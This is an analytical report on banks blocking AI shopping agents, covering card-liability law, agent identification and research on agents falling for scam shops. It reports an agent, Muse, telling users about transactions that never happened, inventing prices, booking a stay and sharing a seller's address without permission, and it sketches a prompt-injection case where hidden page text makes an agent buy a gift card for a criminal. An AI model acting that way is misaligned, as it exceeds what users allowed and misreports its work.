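Card companies are at an earlier stage. More than 175 issuers in 45 markets have joined a Visa program to test purchases that agents make with the issuers' cards, according to The Paypers' *Visa extends Agentic Ready to acceptance*. Visa has since opened the program to the merchants' side, where more than 140 participants are still testing how to recognize and process these purchases. Only 23% of merchants can clearly identify traffic from AI, according to survey data in PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra’s Poppy Lets Customers Set Limits for AI Agents*.

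Muse, the agent at the center of the dispute, does not identify itself to ordinary websites. When Amazon blocked Muse on 20 September, it complained that the agent "doesn't identify itself when it browses" and that Meta had never told it Muse would use its store. Amazon's terms require agents to include identifying text in their web requests, according to SC Media's *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its marketplace*.

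Amazon has commercial reasons to keep Muse out, since it runs its own shopping agent and earned more than $68 billion in 2025 from advertising that depends on people browsing its pages. But Meta's own statements support the complaint about identity. Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (2026) quotes Meta's launch-day statement that Muse's browsing "will appear as your activity", and finds no entry for Muse in Meta's published list of crawlers. Maynard also lists Muse and Instinct among the agents that offer no verifiable identity, and writes that OpenAI's Dots signs only some of its requests.

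Amazon recognized Muse anyway and hasn't explained how. Amazon could observe Muse's visits to its own site, so its success doesn't show that JPMorgan can do the same. Amazon also may not be able to recognize every agent. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) reports that Amazon, in its lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity, alleged that it couldn't distinguish the activity of Perplexity's shopping agent from a human user's.

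Meta has since begun work on a remedy with Sierra, which makes AI for customer service. In October they introduced the Personal Agent Protocol, or Poppy. An agent that uses Poppy identifies itself to a business, and the customer decides whether the agent may only view an account or also make changes. Muse used Poppy in a live demonstration to get a mortgage preapproval letter. OpenAI and Visa are among the companies helping to design the protocol, but card payments are only a possible later addition, according to The Paypers' *Meta and Sierra develop AI agent protocol*. The partners were still working out the protocol's requirements when the health-data company HealthEx (2026) joined on 13 November.

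### Knowing the agent but not the customer

Authenticating an agent doesn't establish whether the customer permitted its actions. Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access* (2026) recounts Cloudflare's example of Ezra, a personal assistant who runs errands for four clients. If one client disputes a purchase, the store, which dealt only with Ezra, can't prove who ordered it. If a bank catches one client using Ezra to guess passwords, it can only ban Ezra, which shuts out the other three.

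Muse has millions of users, so a signature could prove to a shop that an order came from Muse, but not that a particular customer asked for it. An issuer can link the charge to a cardholder through the card number, but the signature doesn't show what that person told the agent to buy. Cloudflare has proposed a way for websites to distinguish the users behind one agent without requiring all of them to reveal their names, and the company is still forming a working group to develop it.

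Visa's advice to banks, *Agentic Commerce* (2026), acknowledges a similar gap. It says that existing systems can accommodate passkeys, tokens and the Trusted Agent Protocol, but that payments without a person present need new ways to verify both the agent and the customer's intent. The spending instruction behind an agentic token provides only part of that verification.

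## When a purchase counts as authorized, and who bears the loss

When an agent buys the wrong thing with a credit card, who bears the loss depends largely on whether the customer let it use the card. If they did, they generally owe the money, though they may have another reason to dispute the charge, such as an order that never arrived. If they didn't, under US law they owe at most $50, and nothing for most online purchases.

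### The $50 limit

In 1970, Congress amended the Truth in Lending Act, the main US law on consumer credit, to limit cardholders' liability for unauthorized use. Under that provision, in Title 15 of the U.S. Code, a cardholder owes at most $50, and nothing for unauthorized charges made after the issuer learns of the problem. The issuer can't collect even the $50 unless it has warned the customer about this liability, explained how to report a lost card, and provided a way to identify the card's rightful user.

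Regulation Z, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes with official comments, defines unauthorized use in *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*. It is use of the card by another person who has no "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and from which the cardholder receives no benefit. Both conditions must hold, as America's Credit Unions' *Credit Card Liability Limits, How Card Issuers Are the Big Loser* explains. If a roommate takes the card without asking and pays the cardholder's phone bill with it, the cardholder has benefited, so the liability limit doesn't apply.

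If a thief steals a customer's physical credit card, the customer owes at most $50 of whatever the thief spends before the customer reports it. But if the thief orders online with only the card number, expiry date and security code, the customer owes nothing, because those details don't identify the person who enters them. Agents normally pay online, so a customer whose agent had no authority would usually owe nothing.

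A contract or state law can lower these amounts for a consumer but can't raise them. If the issuer sues a customer for an unpaid charge, it has to prove that the customer authorized the use or that the conditions for the $50 liability were met. In *Crestar Bank v. Cheevers*, a bank sued a customer for $4,231.76 plus interest, and he said he hadn't made or authorized most of the charges. A DC appeals court upheld a ruling in his favor because the bank hadn't proved that he had.

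### Actual, implied and apparent authority

Regulation Z leaves the meaning of "authority" to state law or other applicable law. The definitions below follow general principles of agency law, which governs when one person can act for another.

Actual authority is permission the cardholder gives, as in "buy me running shoes for up to $200". Implied authority is unstated permission that reasonably follows from the task or from past dealings. For example, someone told to order shoes online can usually pay for shipping too, within the budget.

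A user has apparent authority when the cardholder's own conduct gives someone else good reason to believe that the user has permission. For example, a parent may let a teenager use the card at the same shop for years and then privately forbid it. The teenager may still have apparent authority there because the shop doesn't know about the change.

Under an official comment to Regulation Z, a cardholder who gives a relative or coworker a card and permission to use it owes the charges even if that person goes beyond the permission. This responsibility lasts until the cardholder tells the issuer that the person may no longer use the card.

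Courts have applied the same principle to large overcharges. In *Martin v. American Express*, which an Alabama appeals court decided in 1978, a man lent his card to a business associate and, by his account, told him to charge no more than $500. The associate charged about $5,300. The cardholder had written to American Express asking it not to let the account exceed $1,000. The court still held him responsible, reasoning that a dishonest cardholder could otherwise let friends run up large bills and then pay only $50.

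A federal appeals court reached a similar result in *Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation Systems* in 1991. Towers had let a pilot use its fuel card for some flights, and he charged about $89,000 of fuel for others. The court held Towers responsible because the pilot had apparent authority, meaning that his possession of the card led fuel sellers to reasonably believe he was allowed to use it.

If a court finds any of these forms of authority, the $50 limit no longer applies. The customer's liability then depends on the card contract and state law, according to *Credit Cards, Credit Reports and Fraud*, a 1996 law-journal article.

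### An agent as a borrower of the card

Banks plan to treat an agent like a relative or friend the customer has given the card to. JPMorgan's contract already supports this approach. Chase's *Cardmember Agreement Rates and Fees Table*, in a version with rates from spring 2026, makes the customer responsible for use by an authorized user or "anyone else that you permit to use your account". JPMorgan can amend the agreement, so a later version may mention agents directly.

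The customer also has to notify Chase when they want the other person to stop using the account. A customer who removes Muse from their phone may therefore still be responsible for its purchases if Muse has the raw card number. The safer course is to tell Chase and ask for a new number.

The comparison with a friend isn't perfect, because Regulation Z refers to use by a "person" and Chase's agreement to "anyone", and software is neither. But this gap probably doesn't help the customer. If a court treats the agent as a tool, like a web browser, the customer is using the card. If it treats the agent's developer as the user, the customer gave that company permission. Either way, the purchase would count as authorized, at least when the agent is trying to carry out the customer's request.

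Apparent authority is harder to apply, because a shop that receives a raw card number may think it is dealing with the cardholder and so have no belief about an agent's permission. The comment about borrowed cards is therefore a firmer basis for holding the customer responsible. It was written with people and plastic cards in mind, but a customer who deliberately gives an agent the card details has done much the same thing as lending someone a card.

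### Disputing a purchase the customer authorized

A customer who authorized a purchase can still report a "billing error" if they refused the goods or the shop didn't deliver them as agreed. The CFPB's *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution* covers late deliveries, wrong quantities and items that differ from the order, but not complaints about the quality of goods the customer has accepted.

The customer has 60 days to dispute a charge, starting when the issuer sends the first statement showing it. Under Chase's agreement, they have to write to the bank, since a phone call or electronic message doesn't oblige it to investigate. Chase must acknowledge the letter within 30 days and resolve the dispute within two billing cycles, or 90 days at most. The customer doesn't have to pay the disputed amount in the meantime, and Chase can't report it as overdue.

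Customers have a narrower remedy for complaints about quality. If the shop refuses to fix the problem, the customer can sometimes bring the same contract claims against the card issuer that they could bring against the shop. The purchase generally must be over $50 and take place in the customer's home state or within 100 miles of their address, and the customer can withhold only what they still owe on it. State law determines where an online purchase takes place, so the outcome may vary.

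Customers hold these rights against the issuer. After crediting the customer, the issuer may be able to recover the money from the shop through a chargeback, but the card networks have their own rules on what counts as proof. JPMorgan could therefore owe the customer a refund and still lose the chargeback dispute with the shop.

### Five purchases that go wrong

In each case below, the customer has given an agent the raw number of a Chase credit card and asked it to buy running shoes. The answers are predictions based on the federal rules and on older court decisions involving people rather than AI agents.

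| What goes wrong | Authorized use? | Main remedy | Who probably pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent orders the wrong size | Yes | The shop's return policy | The customer, if the shop refuses a return |
| The agent spends $240 despite a $200 limit | Probably | The shop's return policy | The customer |
| A fake shop takes $200 and sends nothing | Probably | Dispute for goods not delivered | The fake shop, or its acquirer if the shop has vanished |
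| Hidden text makes the agent buy a gift card for a criminal | Unclear | Dispute for unauthorized use | The customer if authorized; otherwise the gift-card shop or JPMorgan |
| A thief steals the card number from the agent's developer | No | Dispute for unauthorized use | Usually the shop that accepted the number |

If a customer asks an agent to buy size 9 shoes and it orders a size 10, the mistake doesn't make the card use unauthorized, because the agent had permission to buy shoes. The customer also can't claim that the shop failed to deliver as agreed, because it sent what the agent ordered. If the agent had ordered a 9 and the shop had sent a 10, the customer could report a billing error.

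The customer's best option is to send the shoes back. If the shop accepts returns, the customer may lose only the shipping cost, and the shop pays to handle the return. If the sale is final, the customer keeps the wrong shoes or tries to recover the money from the agent's developer. A promise from the developer or issuer to cover agents' mistakes, such as American Express's protection, could change who pays but not whether the use was authorized.

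Suppose the customer sets a limit of $200, but the agent buys a pair for $240. This resembles the Alabama case, in which the borrower had a $500 limit and spent about ten times as much. The customer probably owes the full $240. The shop charged the price it had advertised, so there is no billing error. If it had advertised $200 and then charged $240, the customer could dispute the extra $40.

An agentic token could give the customer a better argument. If a $240 charge got through despite the network's check on the spending limit, the bank would have a harder time arguing that it had reason to believe the agent could spend that much. The Alabama cardholder's letter to American Express didn't free him from liability, but a letter about the whole account is weaker evidence than a limit attached to a particular purchase.

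Suppose a customer asks an agent to buy shoes, and it pays $200 to a convincing but fake online shop. The payment itself was probably authorized, because the customer asked for the purchase, even though the seller was dishonest. But the customer can dispute the charge because the shoes never arrived, and doesn't have to contact the shop first.

JPMorgan would credit the $200 and try to recover it through a chargeback. The acquirer would bear the loss if the criminals had already emptied the shop's account. If they also used the card number for a separate $500 purchase, that charge would be unauthorized and the customer would owe none of it.

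A customer probably keeps the right to dispute missing goods if the agent pays with Stripe's one-time virtual card. An official comment extends the right to purchases through a payment intermediary as long as the customer's card provides the credit at the time of the purchase and for the same amount. Stripe's charge to the Chase card appears to meet both conditions. A customer who loaded $500 into a payment account and later spent $200 of it on the shoes would not have this right.

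Suppose that while comparing shoes, the agent opens a web page with hidden instructions to buy a $200 gift card and email the code to a criminal. This kind of attack is called prompt injection, and National Law Review lists it among the new fraud risks for banks.

Under the official comments to Regulation Z, a cardholder is responsible when someone who borrowed the card exceeds the permission they were given, which favors the bank. But the comments also count a transaction that someone initiates through fraud as unauthorized use, which favors the customer. The dispute therefore depends on whether the agent or the criminal initiated the purchase.

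The bank could argue that the agent used the card, and that a friend who falls for a scam while using a borrowed card has still used it with permission. The customer could answer that the criminal took control of the agent and used it to spend the money, and that they never asked for a gift card and gained nothing from it. The customer's argument seems stronger when the purchase has nothing to do with the task. If the hidden text had only persuaded the agent to choose an overpriced pair of shoes, the case would look much more like a bad purchase than a theft.

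The customer couldn't dispute the charge as undelivered, since the shop sent the gift card code to the address in the order. If the use was authorized, the customer pays. Otherwise, JPMorgan has to remove the charge and may try to recover the money from the gift-card shop, which also followed the order it received. With a one-time virtual card, the customer could notice and reject the request for a gift card.

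Criminals break into the developer's systems, copy the customer's card number and use it to order a television. Giving the developer the number didn't authorize the thieves to use it. Because they used only the number and other details printed on the card, the customer owes nothing.

JPMorgan removes the charge, and the loss usually falls on the shop that sold the television. If the shop ran a 3-D Secure check, JPMorgan often bears the loss instead. Whoever bears it may have a claim against the developer for failing to protect the card number.

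The answer should be the same if a thief breaks into the customer's Muse account and tells the agent to buy the television, because the thief still has no permission. But that purchase would be harder to dispute, because the order would come from the customer's usual agent and the bank might reasonably suspect that the customer had requested it and then changed their mind.

### Proving what the customer told the agent

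These answers assume that everyone knows what the customer asked for. In a dispute, JPMorgan may see only a $240 charge from a shoe shop, while the customer's $200 limit is in a chat that the customer and the agent's developer can read. Because JPMorgan has the burden of proof, this is a problem for the bank as well as the customer.

When a customer reports unauthorized use, an issuer that wants to hold them liable must conduct a reasonable investigation. The CFPB suggests comparing the charge with the customer's past purchases and checking where the goods went. The issuer may also ask for documents or a signed statement, but it can't reject the claim just because the customer refuses a particular request.

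Those checks were designed to catch thieves. Delivery of shoes to the customer's home suggests that the customer or someone close to them placed the order, but it doesn't show whether an agent misunderstood its instructions. The checks are also of little use against a customer who asked for the shoes and now denies it.

The agent's records could help show what the customer told it to do. Agentic tokens and one-time virtual cards leave better evidence, because the customer has confirmed the spending limit or the exact purchase. Such evidence could protect an honest customer whose agent ignored a limit, and help the bank against a customer who falsely denies requesting a purchase.

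### Debit cards

Debit cards come under Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic payments from bank accounts. In the copy from Lexaris, a transfer is unauthorized only if the person who initiated it had no "actual authority". The definition doesn't mention implied or apparent authority, and that omission might seem to help a customer whose agent overspends.

Regulation E does not count a transfer as unauthorized if it was made by someone to whom the customer gave the card or another means of access, unless the customer had already told the bank that this person no longer had permission. If courts treat an agent like that person, the customer bears the losses from its ordinary mistakes, whether the card is credit or debit.

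Theft can cost a debit customer more. If a card is lost or stolen, the customer's liability is limited to $50 if they tell the bank within two business days of discovering the loss, but can rise to $500 after that. A customer who doesn't report an unauthorized transfer within 60 days of the bank statement can lose more through later transfers. Regulation E also has no rule on undelivered goods like the one for credit cards, so a debit customer who pays a fake shop has to rely on the card network's chargeback rules or the bank's own policy.

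### What banks' warnings change

Several banks have warned customers in recent months that they may have to pay for agents' mistakes. Dimon told customers to understand that "there's a liability transfer", as More reports. TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* reports that Citigroup revised its online agreement in November to make customers responsible for what agents do with access to their accounts, and that Citizens and PNC made similar changes. Wells Fargo's new terms, which took effect on 24 November, treat every transaction by a customer's agent as authorized.

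These warnings mostly concern agents that log in to bank accounts. The word "transfer" is misleading for credit-card purchases, because a customer who lent someone a card was already responsible for that person's purchases. Even with these warnings, federal law limits a customer's liability for a thief's use of a credit card.

Citigroup's terms let the bank treat a stranger's use of login details leaked from an AI service as authorized by the customer, subject to applicable law. A similar term for credit-card numbers would conflict with the federal rule that a cardholder owes nothing when someone without authority orders online using only the number.

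JPMorgan's Digital Services Agreement also focuses on logins. It treats an agent's instructions as the customer's own, and the bank accepts no duty to investigate whether they were valid. The customer is responsible even if the agent misunderstands a request or exceeds its authority. The bank's website terms contain a similar clause, but the customer's other agreements with the bank take precedence over those terms.

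One clause in the Digital Services Agreement could apply to card purchases. It requires customers to keep sensitive details, including card numbers, confidential, and holds them responsible for losses that result from disclosing those details to anyone. JPMorgan might cite this clause against a customer who gave Muse a card number. But the clause appears to cover details used to access accounts through the bank's own digital services. The cardmember agreement would also take priority if the two contracts directly conflicted, and neither can override the federal limit on liability for unauthorized use.

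The central agent terms already appear in the version of the agreement dated 18 March 2026. News reports date the agent terms later, to either 27 October 2026 or 1 January 2027.

The later dates must therefore refer to a revision. More describes the revision as prohibiting outside services from using customers' login details. Exame's *Bancos dos EUA restringem agentes de IA no acesso a contas* (2026) reported on 22 October that JPMorgan had updated the agreement that month. The bank may have published the revision in October with different start dates for different customers, but this is a guess. Exame also points out that the agreement states the bank's position on liability, which a court might not accept in every dispute.

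Shops are writing their own terms for purchases by AI agents. Michelle (2026) reports in *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* that Target treats purchases by a customer's agent as authorized. If an agent orders shoes in the wrong size, such a term may help the shop refuse a refund, but it wouldn't excuse the shop from delivering the shoes.

### How settled the law is

The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for retail banks, says it is unclear how these rules apply to agents. Some lawyers think the split of losses between customer and bank is largely settled. Each view fits some of the five cases. The rules on borrowed cards are fairly clear when an agent chooses the wrong size, and so are the rules on theft when a card number is stolen. Both sets of rules are much less clear when a criminal manipulates an agent that the customer trusted with the card.

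According to National Law Review, regulators have privately indicated that the law on authorization and liability may need clarification. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect agents to test the limits of consumer protection law and perhaps lead to lawsuits. The CFPB could settle the question of manipulated agents more quickly by adding an example to its official comments, which already include examples about relatives and coworkers.

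Courts may take longer to set the precedent that banks and lawyers are waiting for. Chase's cardmember agreement sends most disputes to private arbitration if either side requests it, unless the customer opted out within 60 days of opening the account. The main exception is small-claims court, whose decisions rarely bind other courts.

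## Whether the block protects customers

The argument that the block protects customers depends on three claims: that AI agents with raw card numbers cause more fraud, mistakes and returns than people who shop for themselves, that banks' existing fraud checks miss these problems, and that a block prevents the harm instead of moving it to another card. JPMorgan hasn't publicly made this argument about cards. Dimon's remark about "rogue agents", which Hong reported, was about bank accounts.

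In September 2026 six other banks, including Bank of America and Capital One, warned that agents could lead to more fraud, scams and disputes, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026). Agents can still pay with Bank of America and Capital One cards, so a bank can take these risks seriously without blocking agents.

### What payments companies have seen

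Some payments executives told the Journal that they were already seeing more fraud and more returns from agents' purchases. In some cases, agents had bought from fake online stores that never delivered. The article, as Mint republished it, gives no rates and doesn't name the executives or their companies. It also doesn't break down the problems by how the agents paid, so the problems may have little to do with raw card numbers.

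A higher return rate could have causes other than agents' mistakes. If early users mostly ask agents to buy clothes and shoes, which people often return anyway, agents will look worse than they are. Agents also make so few purchases that a handful of bad ones can raise the rate noticeably.

No card network, large processor or merchant appears to have published fraud or return rates for customers' agents in 2026. The available figures measure other things, such as returns of products that AI assistants recommended. Blue Yonder, a supply-chain software company, surveyed 2,000 US consumers. Among those who had bought something an AI assistant recommended, 46% had returned at least one such item within a year, according to etailment's *Blue Yonder* (2026). The most common reasons were that the product differed from its description (36%) or didn't fit (23%).

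The survey covers people who took a chatbot's advice, whether or not an agent placed the order. Etailment gives no comparable figure for people who shopped without AI. The 46% is the share of people who returned at least one item, not the share of items returned. Someone who buys ten items in a year, with a 6% chance of returning each, has a 46% chance of returning at least one.

Fraud figures are even less relevant. Signifyd (2026), which sells fraud protection to online shops, found that card-testing attacks, in which criminals try out stolen card numbers, rose 175% in a year. Visa's *SECURITY AND TRUST* reports that malicious transactions started by bots rose 25% in six months, and 40% in the United States. Both figures count attacks by criminals, so they don't measure how often Muse makes a bad purchase for a customer who gave it a card.

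### Muse's mistakes

Reuters reviewed more than two dozen internal posts describing unwanted actions by Muse, Meta's AI agent, according to The Straits Times' *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*. Meta employees reported that Muse had told users about transactions that never took place and had cost them money by making up prices for products they did buy. One employee said the agent had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. Another said it had accidentally enrolled them in premium dog insurance at $888 a month instead of $200, according to Infobae's *Empleados de Meta alertaron que Muse, el agente de IA, accedió a* (2026), which cites Ars Technica.

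If the Airbnb report is accurate, Muse didn't always ask for approval before buying, although Meta says it does. An Associated Press story about selling shows how a customer can misjudge when an agent will ask. Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, had given Muse an "always allow" permission for his Facebook Marketplace profile, but expected it to check with him before accepting offers or sharing personal details. Muse accepted an offer and gave the buyer Robb's address without checking, and the buyer turned up at night, according to Mediafax's *Un bărbat a lăsat un asistent AI să negocieze o vânzare*. In another case, Muse offered a price $100 below the minimum the user had set. Meta acknowledged that error, which is similar to an agent exceeding a spending limit when buying.

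Many of the employees' complaints had nothing to do with cards, so a card block would not prevent those problems. Muse sent one employee two bank balances that weren't his, and Reuters couldn't establish whether they belonged to real people or Muse had invented them. Muse reminded another employee to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

Meta called the cases isolated incidents and said it had fixed many of them. It also told Ars Technica that employees use different versions of Muse from the public. The posts can't show how often Muse goes wrong, since many come from a group set up for reporting faults. Independent testing could help measure this, but Media Drum World's *Meta’s Muse AI shopper* reports that Meta turned down a proposal to test Muse with Britain's Financial Conduct Authority before launching there on 24 November. Meta says it has engaged constructively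 with regulators.

A small shopping test by Reuters went better. Between 9 and 20 November, reporters asked Muse to buy gifts for five fictional relatives for $200 in total, with delivery by the 23rd. Muse asked for approval before completing purchases and stayed within the budget, according to *Can an AI shopping assistant make Santa's job easier?* (2026). It bought sneakers for $68, headphones for $33.73, a pillow for $32.64, a toy and some skincare. It failed to complete a purchase eleven times, in some cases because the shop didn't accept outside agents. Two gifts arrived on time, two came a day late and one hadn't arrived when Reuters published the story.

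Fraud probably doesn't explain the missing gift, since all five gifts were ordered from large chains such as Best Buy and Sephora. For the same reason, the test gave Muse little chance to be fooled by a fake shop.

### Experiments with fake shops

Researchers can test how agents handle scam websites without risking anyone's money. In *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built working copies of 363 reported scam websites and added 53 legitimate sites for comparison. The scams included fake stores, investment schemes and rental listings. Each scam site contained a warning sign that appeared before the agent could pay, such as a rental deposit that wouldn't count toward the rent.

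The researchers tested agents based on six current AI models. Each agent received an ordinary request, such as booking a rental, and could take up to 60 actions on the site. The researchers counted an agent as deceived if it took the final step, usually a payment, even after expressing doubts. In non-delivery scams, the seller takes the money and sends nothing.

| Model | Deceived, all scams | Deceived, non-delivery scams | Completed task on legitimate sites |
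|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 11% | 16% | 94% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 18% | 24% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 18% | 27% | 100% |
| Kimi K3 | 23% | 36% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26% | 33% | 96% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 35% | 49% | 100% |

The non-delivery scams match what the executives described to the Journal, and agents fell for them 31% of the time on average. Agents paid in 28% of all scams that asked for a payment. They gave up passwords, card details or access to a digital wallet in only 2% of the scams that asked for those.

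The 2% is less reassuring when an agent has the raw card number. In several of the study's examples, the agent paid from a balance already saved on the site, but at an ordinary checkout it would have to type in the card details. A single mistake would then cost the customer the price of the shoes and give criminals the card number.

In 220 of the 492 cases in which a scam succeeded, the agent had mentioned a specific risk before going ahead. Agents usually cited the customer's request as their reason for continuing, and some treated a spending limit as approval for unexpected fees. When the researchers asked the same agents directly whether a site was legitimate, the agents identified 97% of the scams, including 95% of the sites that had deceived them.

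With three of the models, the researchers added one sentence to the request, warning that some websites may be scams and telling the agent to check before paying. The rate at which agents were deceived fell by 24 percentage points, while the rate at which they completed tasks on legitimate sites fell by only 3. Developers may therefore be able to prevent many of these losses without a bank declining any honest purchases.

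Wu and colleagues didn't test any people, so their study doesn't show that agents are worse than people. They also didn't test Muse. Every test began with the agent already on the scam site, so the results don't measure how often an agent would find a fake shop on its own.

That missing number matters as much as the deception rate. The share of purchases lost to fake shops is *r* × *d*, where *r* is the share of purchases in which a shopper reaches a fake shop and *d* is the share of those cases in which the shopper pays. Suppose an agent reaches a fake shop once in 1,000 purchases and pays 31% of the time. It would lose 3.1 purchases in 10,000. A person who reaches fake shops equally often but pays half the time would lose 5. If the agent reached them twice as often because it searched more widely for low prices, it would lose 6.2, more than the person.

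Only the 31% in this example comes from the study. But there is some reason to expect agents to encounter more fake shops than people do. Visa warns that criminals can build them specifically for agents, with prices far below the market rate.

### Experiments with honest shops

Agents also make mistakes when the shop is honest. *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026) gave eight agents, all based on freely downloadable models, 100 simulated shopping tasks each. Their success rates for orders with several items ranged from 30% to 67%, and one agent tended to buy more than the customer had asked for.

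An agent can get few individual requirements wrong and still make mistakes in many orders. In *ComboShoppingBench* (2026), a test of shopping for several items on a budget, agents failed about 5% to 7% of individual requirements, but the share of tasks with every requirement met dropped substantially as the number of requirements grew. A customer buying shoes might specify five things: size, width, color, price and delivery date. If the agent has a 5% chance of getting each one wrong, and the errors are independent, about 23% of such orders (1 − 0.95⁵) will contain at least one error.

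Some mistakes don't show up in the payment data. In one case from *Agentic Commerce World* (2026), the customer asked to spend no more than $140, get at least a year's warranty and then put quality first. Two products met the price and warranty requirements. The AI model Claude Sonnet 5 bought the $91 one, which had a quality score of 82, instead of the $108 one, which had a score of 96. The purchase was within budget and the seller was genuine, so a bank would have had no reason to stop it.

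Sellers can also influence what an agent buys. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) asked seven models to choose between two closely matched products, either headphones or coffee machines. One product's description included a short promotional claim. Over 113,472 trials, the researchers raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time.

Six of the promotional conditions differed widely in strength, even though the models chose the promoted product at least 95% of the time in each when prices were equal. The extra price needed to cancel their effect ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%, or from $1.60 to $21.40 on $100 headphones. The models included OpenAI's older GPT-4o, so current agents may behave differently. *AI-Mediation in Retail Markets* (2026) summarizes experiments by Allouah and colleagues, which likewise found that agents respond to ratings,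 endorsements and a product's position in a list, and that their choices vary considerably by model.

People respond to best-seller labels too, and none of these studies measures whether agents are more easily swayed than people. The studies do show that agents make costly mistakes often enough for a bank to worry. They give much less reason to block only raw card numbers, because an agent with a token can also order the wrong shoes. Blocking raw numbers mainly protects against very large overspending and theft of the number, and customers rarely have to pay for theft.

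### What fraud checks can and can't catch

An issuer's fraud score depends partly on how well a charge fits the customer's habits. A $200 order from a phone the customer has used for two years will probably get a low score. The same order at 4 a.m. from an unfamiliar computer in a data center will probably get a higher one, whether it comes from a thief's program or from an agent doing what the customer asked.

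In other cases the information is missing. At a webinar covered in The Paypers' *AI, agentic commerce and the future of fraud teams*, the digital marketplace Kinguin warned that a shop may lose a customer's location and device data if the customer never visits its site.

Missing or misleading data can lead fraud systems to approve bad orders or decline good ones. Riskified, which sells fraud protection, tested purchases made through the checkout in ChatGPT. It found that 34% of the data fraud models normally use was missing and that bad orders were getting through, according to The Paypers' *Riskified report key takeaways*. Chargebacks911, which handles card disputes for merchants, warned that fraud systems were mistaking legitimate agents for malicious bots and declining them. nocash.ro's *Merchants losing revenue as fraud systems misclassify AI shopping agents* (2026) reports that warning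 but gives no error rate.

Both companies have something to sell, and both mainly described checks for merchants. Those checks already made many mistakes with human customers. In Visa's *risk reimagined agentic commerce*, 65% of merchants report wrongly declining or challenging between 2% and 10% of legitimate customers.

Agents could also make fraud checks less useful for customers who never use an agent. Suppose thieves make 100 of every 100,000 charges. A warning sign, such as an unfamiliar computer that fills in forms quickly, appears in half of those thefts and 1% of ordinary purchases. The bank would see the sign 1,049 times, and about 1 in 21 of those charges would be theft. Now suppose agents make 2,000 of the ordinary purchases and always show the sign. The bank would see it 3,029 times, and only about 1 in 61 of those charges would be theft.

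These invented numbers illustrate a real argument for the block. If customers learn that agents don't work with Chase cards and stop trying to use them, a charge that looks automated remains a useful sign of theft. That benefits every cardholder, including those with no interest in AI. The benefit is modest today, when agents make far less than 2% of purchases, but it would grow if agents became popular.

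Fraud scores aren't meant to catch some other problems. If an agent orders the wrong size from a shop the customer uses often, the charge looks normal. Issuers don't catch that mistake when people make it either. If the shop is fake, the bank can decline further charges once enough victims complain, but the first victims have already paid.

Fraud checks miss most ordinary mistakes and some fake shops. They work best against a thief who steals the card number from the agent's developer and goes on a spending spree, which is the danger most specific to raw card numbers. Even then, the spree would stand out less on an account where an agent regularly buys from unfamiliar shops.

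### Where blocked customers go

A customer whose Chase card doesn't work with an agent can try another way to pay. The block's effect on safety depends on which one they choose.

| What the customer does | Bad choices by the agent | Fake shops | Theft of the card number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses another bank's credit card | Same risk | Same risk | Same risk |
| Uses a debit card | Same risk | Weaker legal right to a refund | A thief can take money from the bank account |
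| Uses a one-time virtual card | Customer may notice before approving | Loss limited to the approved amount | The number soon stops working |
| Shops without an agent | None by the agent | Depends on the customer | No new copy with an agent's developer |

If a customer responds to the block by giving the agent a Citi card number, JPMorgan has protected itself from the loss, but the customer is no safer. A customer who gives the agent a debit card number is worse off. Only customers who choose a virtual card or stop using agents clearly avoid the risks of giving an agent their actual card number.

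Suppose an agent causes $10 of harm per customer each year with a raw credit card number, $15 with a debit card and $4 with a virtual card. Before the block, 100 customers whose agents use their credit cards would suffer $1,000 of harm a year. If 50 of them switch to another bank's credit card, 20 to a virtual card and 10 to a debit card, and 20 give up on agents, the total falls to $730. If 60 switch to another bank's credit card, 5 to a virtual card and 30 to a debit card, and 5 give up on agents, it rises to $1,070. These totals leave out the mistakes people make when they shop for themselves and the convenience they lose without an agent. JPMorgan hasn't published anything about what its customers do after a block, so it isn't possible to tell which case is closer to the truth.

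The block may still help by discouraging customers from giving agents their raw card numbers, the least limited way to pay. Customers can choose much safer arrangements. Media Drum World reports that in a British trial with Lloyds Bank and the payments company TrueLayer, an agent bought nine mini pizzas under an agreement that capped its spending per purchase and per month. The agent never received the customer's account security details. A customer whose Chase number doesn't work might set up Stripe's wallet, get used to approving each purchase there, and stop giving agents raw card numbers.

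This argument depends on JPMorgan allowing agents a safer way to pay. It currently lets one-time virtual cards through, which supports the idea that the block is about safety. But Mastercard's switch to agentic tokens may soon end that option for some customers, and JPMorgan has been slow to accept the tokens. If it were worried only about raw card numbers, it would have good reason to adopt tokens quickly. JPMorgan may also be worried about scams, since a token with a $200 limit doesn't stop an agent from paying $200 to a fake shop.

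Michael Spelfogel, the president of Cardless, a card technology company, told the Journal that people already want agents to shop for them and that the technology to do it safely exists. He said banks "can slow this down for a year or two" but can't stop people from using agents to spend their own money. Cardless is working with its network partners to make such purchases possible, so it would profit if banks allowed them.

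He is right that agentic tokens and one-time virtual cards can limit a loss. But Wu and colleagues found that even the best of the six models fell for about one scam in nine, which suggests that the agents themselves aren't yet safe. His phrase about people's own money also fits debit cards better than credit cards, because with a credit card the bank lends the money and may not get all of it back.

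Demand is also weaker than Spelfogel implies. SEON, a fraud-prevention company, surveyed 2,026 US adults in October 2026. Half were uncomfortable with an agent using their card details for a purchase they had requested, though only 34% of Millennials were, according to The Paypers' *SEON survey on consumer trust in AI agents*. Salesforce, a retail software company, found that 8% of US shoppers use agents to buy things, so the block currently makes no difference to most Chase customers. The minority who do want an agent to shop for them can easily get another bank's card, and they are probably the customers most willing to do so.

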